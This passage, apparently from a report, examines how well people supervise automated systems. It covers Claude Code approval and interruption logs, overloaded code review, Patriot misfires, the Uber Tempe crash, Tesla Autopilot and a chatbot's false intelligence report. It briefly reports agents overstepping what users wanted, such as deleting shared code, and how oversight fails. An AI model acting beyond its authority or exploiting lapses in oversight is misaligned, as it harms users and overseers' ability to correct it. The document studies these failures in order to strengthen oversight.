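The video suggests that drivers did not become more attentive, though a manufacturer that tracked only escalations would conclude that they had. The share of time that drivers had no hands on the wheel during and around the initial reminders rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that they also looked away from the road and did other things more often. They had learned how long they could ignore the car before it did something they disliked.

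Mueller and colleagues coded behaviour only in the ten seconds before and after a reminder, so their figures don't describe the rest of the drive. The reminders are also a rough measure of whether drivers had let go of the wheel. In about half of the initial ones, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to register. Even a perfect hand sensor couldn't show whether a driver would avoid a crash, since several drivers on Volvo's test track crashed with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

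A depot that made the supply vehicle's operator press a button every minute would face the same problem. The log would soon show prompt presses, but not whether the operator had looked at the video.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Software companies can observe far more users than car researchers can, because their products already record what people do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it act without asking. They can also interrupt it during a turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

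People with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full auto-approval in about 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 percent to about 9 percent.

The rise in auto-approval could mean that uneventful use has made people trust the agent too much. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that experienced users stop approving each step and watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be a move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The company has a commercial interest in this reading and uses it to argue against rules that require a person to approve every action. Its argument is still a good one, because experienced users also interrupt more often, which would be unlikely if they had stopped watching.

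A higher interruption rate does not necessarily mean that users are supervising the agent more closely. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a request, which does not count as an interruption. When the same user switches to auto-approval, interrupting becomes the main way to stop the agent, so the rate can rise for that reason alone.

Turns may also get longer as users gain experience. If the chance of an interruption in each minute stays constant, doubling the length of a turn raises the chance per turn from 5 to almost 10 percent, enough to explain the whole increase. The median turn across all users stayed at roughly 45 seconds, but experienced users' turns could still have been longer.

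Users also often interrupt for reasons other than catching errors. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions and found that in 32 percent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves.

The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Four more interruptions per 100 turns can be described as a small change or a near doubling, but the interruption rate doesn't measure whether users catch enough errors. Suppose experienced users interrupt 90 of every 1,000 turns, and 29 of those interruptions stop a serious error. The logs of approvals and interruptions would be the same whether the agent made 40 serious errors, of which users caught 73 percent,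 or 200, of which they caught 15 percent.

The most useful thing still to measure is therefore what share of errors users miss and whether that share changes with experience. Other measurements would help explain the result.

| As users gain experience | If trust becomes excessive | If users shift to supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious errors missed | Rises | Stays the same or falls |
| Time between an error and the interruption | Grows | Stays short |
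| Auto-approval of risky actions | Rises along with that of safe ones | Stays low |
| Checking of finished work | Declines for all tasks | Declines mainly for low-risk tasks |

Usage by Anthropic's own staff provides a little evidence about results. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as one would expect if a better agent needed less help. But Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and an error that neither Claude nor the user noticed would have counted as a success.

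### Approval fatigue

Having a person review every action is not necessarily safer than auto-approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests.

That figure is consistent with fatigue but doesn't demonstrate it, because most requests may deserve approval. If 3 of 100 requests are harmful, a user who refuses 7 may have refused all 3 or none of them. Better evidence would be that people approve harmful requests more often and spend less time on each request late in a long session than early in it. A fair comparison of approval with supervision would need the same measurement for both, since a user who clicks "approve" without reading only appears to oversee the system.

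### More code than people can review

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. AI agents have made it much faster to write changes but not to review them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect at a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

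By the end, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

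Workload explains much of the decline, though it could easily be mistaken for growing trust in AI. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore did the same amount of detailed work, but it covered a shrinking share of the changes. Warning them about complacency would do little, because they need more time, fewer changes to review or a better way to choose which ones deserve attention.

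The thinner review did not visibly raise the share of changes that the company later reversed. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but caution that reversals miss many defects and maintenance problems. Someone must notice an error before reversing it, and a reviewer who approves a change without reading it won't notice its errors. The share could also stay steady while harmful changes increased, if harmless changes increased as well. The developers may also have used AI for safer changes.

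Open-source projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines software repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of change, so trust in AI-written code is unlikely to be the only cause of the decline, unless reviewers suspected AI in many changes where the researchers found no trace of it.

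Code reviewers report that their role has changed and that some reviews are less careful. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of the 322 who answered questions about how their work had changed, 71 percent said they now focused more on matters such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. Some trusted automated tools to find smaller defects. But developers also reported fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty in keeping up. The survey's response rate was only 9 percent, so developers with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

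Workload, as well as excess trust or better supervision, can explain why a reviewer approves an agent's changes. A reviewer may know which changes need a careful reading, distrust the agent that wrote them, and still approve them because 40 more are waiting.

### Why experienced users may differ from new ones

People who use a product heavily are rarely typical of those who try it. Anthropic's comparison of users by experience, published on 18 February 2026, covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, and many of the newcomers will never use the agent that much. Heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start, or learned to use it with an earlier tool. Following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would remove much of this problem.

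The product also changes while people are learning it. The Tesla study included 12 versions of the car's software. Anthropic released new models during its study, and later added a mode in which another AI model approves or blocks many of Claude Code's actions. A user who manually approves fewer actions after such a release may be responding correctly to a better system. Comparing new and experienced users on the same day, with the same version, would better separate the effects of experience from those of software changes than comparing monthly averages would.

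Users' work also changes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27 percent. Harder tasks may need more interruptions even if users are no more vigilant, and can make it impractical to approve every step.

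The same analysis gives one reason to think that delegating more can be justified. An instruction from an expert in the task led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions with users of at least intermediate expertise also ended in verified success about twice as often as novice sessions. But expertise in a task is different from familiarity with the agent, and the classification again depended on Claude's reading of the conversation.

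The hardest problem is that nobody knows the agent's true error rate in ordinary use. To test its automatic approval system, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code had tried to go beyond what the user wanted. In each case, an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The collection therefore cannot include errors that everyone missed, which are the ones that matter for measuring supervision.

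### What the logs would need to contain

A log for measuring supervision should record each action's risk, the software version, the level of autonomy and how long the person had used the system without seeing it fail. It should also record refusals, interruptions and the reasons for them, and whether the person opened the work before accepting it. If the person is a reviewer, the log also needs to include the number of changes waiting, which helps to distinguish a reviewer who trusts the system from one who is overloaded.

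Even that log would contain only the errors people caught. To estimate the rest, a company can have independent experts examine a random sample of accepted work. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a month. Users stop 300, all of them serious errors, and accept the other 9,700. If experts examine 1,000 of the accepted actions and find 20 serious errors, users probably missed about 194 among all 9,700. That means they caught about 61 percent of serious errors (300 of 494), with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 50 to 70 percent.

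The experts miss errors too, so the company should add known errors to the sample they review. If the experts find 80 percent of those, the estimate of errors that users missed rises from 194 to about 243, and the users' estimated catch rate falls to 55 percent.

The company could measure supervision more directly by planting known errors, based on real incidents, in the ordinary review stream. Anthropic's log, for example, includes a case where an agent deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction. The test version would be a permission request that does nothing if the user approves it. For code review, software could withdraw a deliberately faulty change as soon as someone accepts it. Users who run the agent on auto-approval never see permission requests, so their test would be a visible but harmless wrong action. The company would log whether they interrupted it or found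 it afterwards.

To measure the effect of familiarity, the company could randomly assign new users to encounter their first planted error after 20, 200 or 700 sessions. It should then compare only those who eventually complete 700, so that every group contains the same kind of user. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 70 percent would take about 290 people per group, which is large for a laboratory study but a tiny fraction of the roughly 235,000 people in Anthropic's June analysis.

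As with staged faults at the supply depot, users would have to consent beforehand and the planted errors would have to be rare. The company can check whether the tests are making people more alert by keeping a group that gets no planted errors and comparing how often each group refuses harmless requests.

Car makers can't plant steering errors on public roads, but they could invite separate groups of owners to a test track after one month, six months and a year, and stage a fault beside a soft obstacle. The owners would be more alert there than on their way to work. If that effect is similar in every group, though, a larger share of owners missing the fault in the later groups would still be evidence that familiarity had weakened their supervision.

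## Accident investigations

While most errors in the logs of ordinary use were caught, accident investigators examine errors that nobody caught in time. They can often reconstruct these errors from data recorders, interviews and company files. The people who ran the systems involved had trained, tested or approved the human-machine teams that failed.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar and classifies them by how they move. It can fire by itself or leave the decision to its operators.

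The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado found that the system had misclassified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not see the wider air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. They were fully trained, but their instructors had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

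In a 2005 report summary on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust the software. That arrangement suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software correctly labeled all nine missiles but mislabeled one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false labels, and nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screen would be friendly aircraft. At the same error rate, almost every missile label would be right in an exercise with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft. A crew could therefore learn in training to trust the software far more than was justified in the war.

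In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had studied the incidents for the US Army, blamed them on unwarranted trust in the automation and on crew training that consisted too much of routine drills and too little of judging the system's output. Before the war, testers had seen the software misclassify aircraft, but the Army had neither fully corrected the problem nor taught crews to expect it.

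Hawley describes trust that the army taught, so operators can trust the system too much from their first day. His diagnosis doesn't establish that a more sceptical crew would have saved the Tornado. The crew had no identification signal, no link to headquarters and what appeared to be a missile on its way, so holding fire would have looked dangerous too. A test might have exposed the problem by giving crews the same broken link and many friendly aircraft, some with faulty identification equipment, and counting how many they shot down.

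### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

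The car was a Volvo XC90, and Uber's own software did all the driving on a mapped route. The operator was on the loop, meaning she had to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. She had completed at least three weeks of training, in a programme that used motorised dummies as pedestrians, and had since supervised the software on this route 73 times. Uber had never disciplined her, and had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

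| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---:|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Still suppresses braking | Looks up |
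| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when she steers | Begins to steer left |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded the record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane.

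Uber had added the one-second delay so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within set limits, not just to soften the impact. Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber's design disabled it whenever the test software was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed its sensors worked perfectly.

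An attentive operator would probably have had enough time to stop the car. NTSB investigators established that the operator had a clear line of sight 5.6 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian was about 107 metres ahead. The car was travelling at almost 20 metres a second and could have stopped on that road in about 22 metres, so she could have taken about 4.3 seconds to react and still have stopped short of the pedestrian. If she had waited for an alert issued when the software recognised the emergency, she would have had almost no time to react.

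She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log recorded no interaction at that time, and her account with a video service had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same section of road during the first loop, about 23 minutes before the crash.

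The operator might have passed a conventional takeover test. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control three seconds after the software announced that it was disengaging. To expose the problem, testers would have needed to stage a situation in which the software failed without an alert, such as a dummy crossing a closed track at night in front of operators who had already supervised many trips alone. The same crossing staged without an operator could have revealed the software's error.

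NTSB investigators called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Her 73 trips are consistent with trust that grew with use, but the figures on where she looked cover only the last trip. She may have watched her phone from her first week working alone. Uber's cars had cameras facing the operator, and comparing video from her early and late trips could have helped show whether her distraction grew over time.

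Uber managers said they spot-checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Because the checks mostly followed reports, the count of 18 can't be used to estimate how many operators used their phones.

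Random checks would have taken little work. If a reviewer had looked at ten random, widely separated moments from a trip like her last one, the chance of never finding her looking down at the console would have been 0.66^10, or about 1.6 percent.

### Tesla's Autopilot

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after cars using it hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The drivers were on the loop, meaning they supervised the system, and were ordinary owners with no common training and very different amounts of experience.

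NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in its Autopilot investigation, which it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Where the records allowed an estimate, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's weak checks on driver engagement did not suit a system that drivers could use so freely.

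Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. Its remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update was enough. Some updated cars had crashed, and drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

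Crashes after the update do not show that it failed, since a remedy that halved the risk would still leave half the crashes. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates before and after it for the same kind of driving. A test should also record where drivers look, because people in the month-long Tesla study learned how long they could ignore reminders. It would have been better to test owners with a year's experience, using a stationary obstacle on a closed track, than new drivers who had just heard the instructions.

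That second inquiry was still open at the end of 2025, as were two investigations of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable supervised system. NHTSA opened one in October 2024 after crashes in poor visibility, and the other in October 2025 after reports that cars had broken traffic laws, for instance by running red lights.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

A more recent case involved a chatbot, and the evidence comes from unnamed sources rather than an official inquiry. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

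Citing CNN's story, Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* describes how an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

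Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites four sources for the claim that the military moved to intercept the ship, and two for the claim that armed personnel were preparing to board it. Aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot was wrong.

That late examination is the only check these accounts establish. They do not show whether the analyst compared the chatbot's answer with the original intelligence, or whether anyone reviewed the report before it went out. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that CNN's story also does not make clear how the error was discovered. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used, and neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command for the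 Pacific answered its questions. Some retellings overstate the evidence. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes a near attack, whereas the sources described preparations to intercept and board the ship. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source.

Keating calls the incident apparently a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but nobody has published how experienced the analyst was, how long the work took or what the analyst thought of the chatbot. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of CNN's story, several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust such tools without questioning them enough. Some older officials also blamed pressure to produce intelligence faster. As with the overloaded code reviewers, the cause may have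 been lack of time rather than excess trust.

The report looked like the intelligence reports its recipients were used to trusting. They apparently learned only at the end that AI had been involved, so until then they could not adjust their trust to account for the chatbot.

The armed forces could test the whole chain in an exercise by planting a wrong cargo identification in a chatbot's answer, letting analysts write the report with their usual tools, and recording who catches the error and when. Labelling half the reports as AI-assisted would show whether recipients check those reports more carefully.

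### Errors that people caught

Accident files contain too few successes to show how well supervision works. Suppose the supply vehicle makes 1,000 dangerous errors over several years, and 30 cause accidents, each while the operator was looking away. If operators caught the other 970, supervision worked 97 percent of the time. If 900 errors did no harm because the track happened to be empty, operators caught only 70 of the remaining 100, yet the 30 accident reports would be the same.

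A few rescues become known. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. But most operators who correct a machine in time carry on working, and the event may not even be logged. Crash counts can also be incomplete. NHTSA noted that Tesla received automatic crash data mostly from crashes in which an airbag or similar device fired, which are only about 18 percent of the crashes US police record.

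Knowing the outcome also makes a hazard look easier to spot. Four days after the Tempe crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague with a bicycle and saw her from 637 feet away. At the speed of the original trip, that would have been almost ten seconds before impact. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew somebody would be there. Uber's later simulation has a similar weakness. The software braked more than four seconds before the original impact, but engineers had revised it after learning what had gone wrong.

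### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame a complex system's failure on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator instead absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

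Only the operator was held criminally responsible for the Tempe crash. One prosecutor's office decided in 2019 that it had no basis for charging Uber. Another charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The NTSB, whose rules bar it from assigning blame, covered the company at length in its findings. But its statement of probable cause begins with the operator's failure to monitor the road, and lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

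Under Elish's argument, some operators can still be at fault. The Tempe operator broke a rule she knew, and she probably had time to prevent the death. The Patriot crew followed their training, but they had a minute to decide and lacked much of the relevant information. Investigators can separate such cases by asking whether a typical operator with the same experience, display and workload would have done better. If most would also have failed, replacing the operator will not fix the problem in the team.

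### Decisions that experiments leave out

Accident investigators can trace how managers decided, under pressures that a laboratory rarely reproduces, who sat at the controls, what equipment worked and how long the work lasted. In an experiment, the experimenter usually makes those decisions.

When the Tempe operator began training, each of Uber's cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, the company gave both jobs to the driver. A new tablet had made recording easier, and using one person per car let the company run more cars. NTSB investigators found that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard.

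Uber also had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's emergency braking. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Each decision removed a layer of protection and made safety depend more on one person's attention. Yet Uber had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. A laboratory study of one operator and one car would have taken all these decisions as given.

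Accident records also show how operators behave when the stakes are real. Uber's operators knew that they could lose their jobs for using a phone and that a mistake might kill someone, but at least 18 had used one before the crash. Low stakes therefore cannot fully explain the inattention researchers find in laboratories.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also removed the one-second delay and limited testing to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Because Uber made all these changes at once, no one could tell from a better safety record how much each one had helped.

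## Setting and approving the limits of each level

After the Tempe crash, Uber adopted a speed limit and a short loop for its self-driving cars. These limits restrict where and how fast the machine may drive, but they don't establish whether an operator who has been round the loop 500 times will still notice when the software fails. Testers need evidence about both the machine and the operator before they can treat a limit as an autonomy boundary.

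To get that evidence, engineers define the levels of autonomy and the changes between them, and analysts look for hazards in that design. Testers then search simulations for conditions in which performance changes sharply, put new and experienced operators into those conditions, and repeat the most important cases live. Officials approve the system for one task at a time, and testers monitor it in use and retest it after updates.

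The US Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook describes most of these steps, but as separate methods rather than one sequence. It is advisory and covers only military systems that act physically. It excludes business software and decision aids, so it would not cover the chatbot behind the false report about a Chinese ship.

### Defining levels and transitions

Suppose the supply vehicle has three levels: remote driving, supervised self-driving and unsupervised trips. Before anyone can test these levels, engineers have to state who can start each change of level, how the operator learns of it, and what the vehicle does if the change fails.

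| Change of level | Who can start it | How the operator learns of it | If the change fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote to supervised | Operator | Screen shows "vehicle is steering" | Vehicle stays stopped |
| Supervised to remote | Either | Tone, then "you are steering" | Vehicle stops on the track |
| Supervised to unsupervised | Operator | Screen asks for confirmation | Vehicle waits |
| Unsupervised to supervised | Either | Call to the operator's radio | Vehicle stops and reports its position |

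In this design, the vehicle can't change directly between remote driving and unsupervised trips. Forbidding these two of the six possible changes and reserving two others for the operator cuts the tester's cases from twelve to six.

### Finding hazards in the handovers

Many hazards arise when every part works as designed but the parts act on different information. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding them. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a flooded vehicle, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what feedback they receive. For each command, they ask when giving or withholding it would be unsafe, then work out why a person or program might do so.

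The third step uses four standard questions. Here they are applied to one command, the operator's takeover of the supply vehicle.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example near the ford |
|---|---|
| The operator doesn't give it | Vehicle drives into deep water |
| The operator gives it at a dangerous moment | Takeover cancels braking that the vehicle had already begun |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Operator takes the controls with the front wheels in the water |
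| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Operator lets go before self-driving resumes, so nobody steers |

Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, analyze the landing of an uncrewed aircraft. The software estimates the crosswind from how far the aircraft slips sideways at altitude, and it abandons the landing because the estimated wind is too strong, although fuel is low. The remote operator has heard from the ground that the wind is fine, and the software's reports don't include crosswind, so the operator expects the aircraft to land. The operator requests another landing instead of forcing one, and the software abandons that too, with even less fuel left. Separate tests of the software and the operator could miss this problem, because nothing has broken, the software follows its rule, and the operator acts sensibly on the available information.

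Bowers, a flight test engineer with the US Air Force, and Thomas, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also applied the method to a real aircraft. In July 2023 the 40th Flight Test Squadron flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of a neural network that had learned to fly by trial and error in simulation. Separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the network. The squadron relied on automatic limits in the aircraft, further limits in the autonomy software, and a remote pilot who could switch the network off at any time.

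The team did the analysis after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight. Over three sessions totalling 11 days, including training, they assumed that the network might do anything at any moment and examined whether the protections around it would be enough. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures.

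Several issues concerned the handover between pilot and software. The remote pilot's display showed when the aircraft was in "autonomy mode", but Bowers and Thomas explain that the network was not always in control in that mode. In the abstract of their 2023 paper, given in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, they write that confusion over who was flying could be catastrophic. A scripted manoeuvre that levelled the aircraft before returning it to the pilot also introduced risks.

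The aircraft's automatic limits also had flaws. They capped each of the network's commands separately, so they could not block a dangerous combination of commands that were each within limits. They also did not account for earlier commands, so the network could have made the aircraft swing back and forth with growing force.

The 50 issues remained after the required reviews had finished, so those reviews were not enough to find ambiguous handovers. This timing is better evidence than the count, which does not measure how much safer the flight became because STPA does not assign each issue a probability or severity. Nobody ran another method for the same 11 days as a comparison, and the guidebook warns that the quality of the results depends heavily on the analysts.

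Bowers and Thomas also regretted that the analysis came so late. The aircraft's design was already fixed, so the team often had to write a procedure where changing the design would have been better. A display that clearly shows who is flying removes the ambiguity, while a procedure gives the pilot one more thing to remember under pressure. The team recommends using STPA during design.

The method has spread beyond this aircraft. Hobbs et al. (2022) applied it to a ground station, a crewed lead aircraft and a neural-network wingman to derive limits that software could enforce in flight. A report sponsored by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, summarises a joint effort by civil aviation authorities to learn STPA and judge its value for aviation safety.

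Testers can turn each scenario from such an analysis into a seeded failure. In a simulator, for example, the screen could show "autonomy mode" after the software has stopped flying the aircraft, and testers could time how long pilots take to realise that nobody is in control. They could then repeat the test with a clearer display.

### Searching for the edge

STPA can help testers identify what could go wrong, but not the visibility, slope or speed at which it would happen. To find those values, testers can simulate the machine under many conditions and look for points where a small change in conditions greatly changes the result.

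With the supply vehicle in fog, for example, testers simulate several hundred obstacles at each of five degrees of visibility and record how often the vehicle stops in time.

| Visibility | Obstacles at which the vehicle stops in time |
|---:|---:|
| 100 m | 99% |
| 80 m | 99% |
| 60 m | 98% |
| 40 m | 81% |
| 20 m | 64% |

The steep drop begins between 60 and 40 metres. Testers then simulate 50 metres, keep the half that contains the start of the drop, and divide it again. Three steps narrow the range from 20 metres to 2.5, bringing the total to eight batches of simulations. Testing every 2.5 metres from 100 down to 20 would take 33 batches.

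The search saves little testing when only one condition varies, but the saving grows quickly when testers vary fog, slope, speed and radio strength together. The guidebook lists statistical tools that automate the search. It also describes automatic domain randomisation, in which software varies conditions such as lighting, terrain and sensor noise to produce situations that a person might not think of. Random variation helps because a search that starts from five widely spaced points can miss a narrow problem, such as glare from a low sun in thin fog.

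Testers need to look for the point where performance crosses a written limit as well as for sudden changes, because performance can become unacceptable gradually. If it falls by two percentage points for every 10 metres of lost visibility, no part of the curve is steep, yet the vehicle eventually stops being good enough.

The search results also depend on how closely the simulation matches real conditions. If the simulated fog is uniform but the fog on the track is patchy, the drop may come at a different visibility on the track, or the vehicle may fail only where the fog suddenly thickens. The guidebook therefore treats the results as a guide to where to concentrate real-world testing.

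Testers then run trials with operators on both sides of the drop, for instance at 60 metres and at 45. Some operators should be new, and others should have supervised the vehicle for many uneventful hours, because the two groups may fail under different conditions. The simulated machine performs worst in thick fog, which gives even a complacent operator some reason to pay attention. But an experienced operator may be least reliable on a clear afternoon after a month without incident. Testers have to add such easy conditions deliberately, because a search based only on the machine's performance would never select them.

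### A takeover limit that experience overturns

An acceptable limit can become unsafe as operators grow familiar with the machine, even if the machine doesn't change. Suppose a faster version of the supply vehicle drives itself on a paved road at 20 metres a second, or 72 kilometres an hour. It can't steer through roadworks, so it issues a takeover request when it is 180 metres away from them. The operator must be steering properly nine seconds later, when the vehicle reaches the roadworks, but doesn't need to stop.

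Takeover times usually bunch together at the fast end with a long tail of slow ones. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a normal curve, has this shape. If *m* is the median time and *σ* the standard deviation of the logarithms, then 99 percent of takeovers are complete within:

t₉₉ = m × e^(2.33σ)

In tests with new operators, the median is 2.5 seconds and *σ* is 0.5, so t₉₉ is about 8.0 seconds. The vehicle covers 160 metres in that time, so the 180-metre warning is long enough. Now suppose the median rises to 3.5 seconds after months of uneventful driving and *σ* stays the same.

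| | New operators | Experienced operators |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median takeover time | 2.5 s | 3.5 s |
| 99 percent are in control within | 8.0 s | 11.2 s |
| Distance covered in that time | 160 m | 224 m |
| Takeovers too late for a 180 m warning | 0.5% | 2.9% |

If 99 percent of takeovers must succeed, the same machine passes with new operators but fails with experienced ones. A rise of only one second in the median takeover time adds more than three seconds at the slow end and makes late takeovers nearly six times as common.

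These figures are invented. Experience could also make operators faster, as an earlier takeover did in the driving studies. Practice at taking over is a different kind of experience from long periods without needing to take over, so testers have to measure the kind that real operators will have.

The safety engineers can respond by changing the machine, the limit or the operators' training. The vehicle could warn 224 metres ahead, if its sensors reach that far. Otherwise the engineers could lower the speed limit. The highest acceptable speed is *D*/t₉₉, where *D* is the warning distance. For 180 metres and 11.2 seconds, that is 16 metres a second, or about 58 kilometres an hour. If heavy rain shortens the warning distance to 130 metres, the limit falls to about 42 kilometres an hour. Regular practice might bring the median back down, but the testers would have to confirm that before restoring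 the original speed.

These limits would still be too generous if the estimates came from a small group. If the same median and spread had been measured in only 30 experienced operators, a tester should allow about 16 seconds instead of 11.2 to be 95 percent confident that the limit covers 99 percent of takeovers. The calculation also assumes that everyone eventually responds. If one operator in 200 has fallen asleep, no warning distance is long enough for that operator, and the vehicle must be able to stop by itself.

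If the operator had to stop before an obstacle instead of steering through roadworks, firm braking at 5 metres per second squared would use 40 of the 180 metres, leaving seven seconds for the takeover. About 2 percent of new operators and 8 percent of experienced ones would take over too late.

### Different tests in, on and out of the loop

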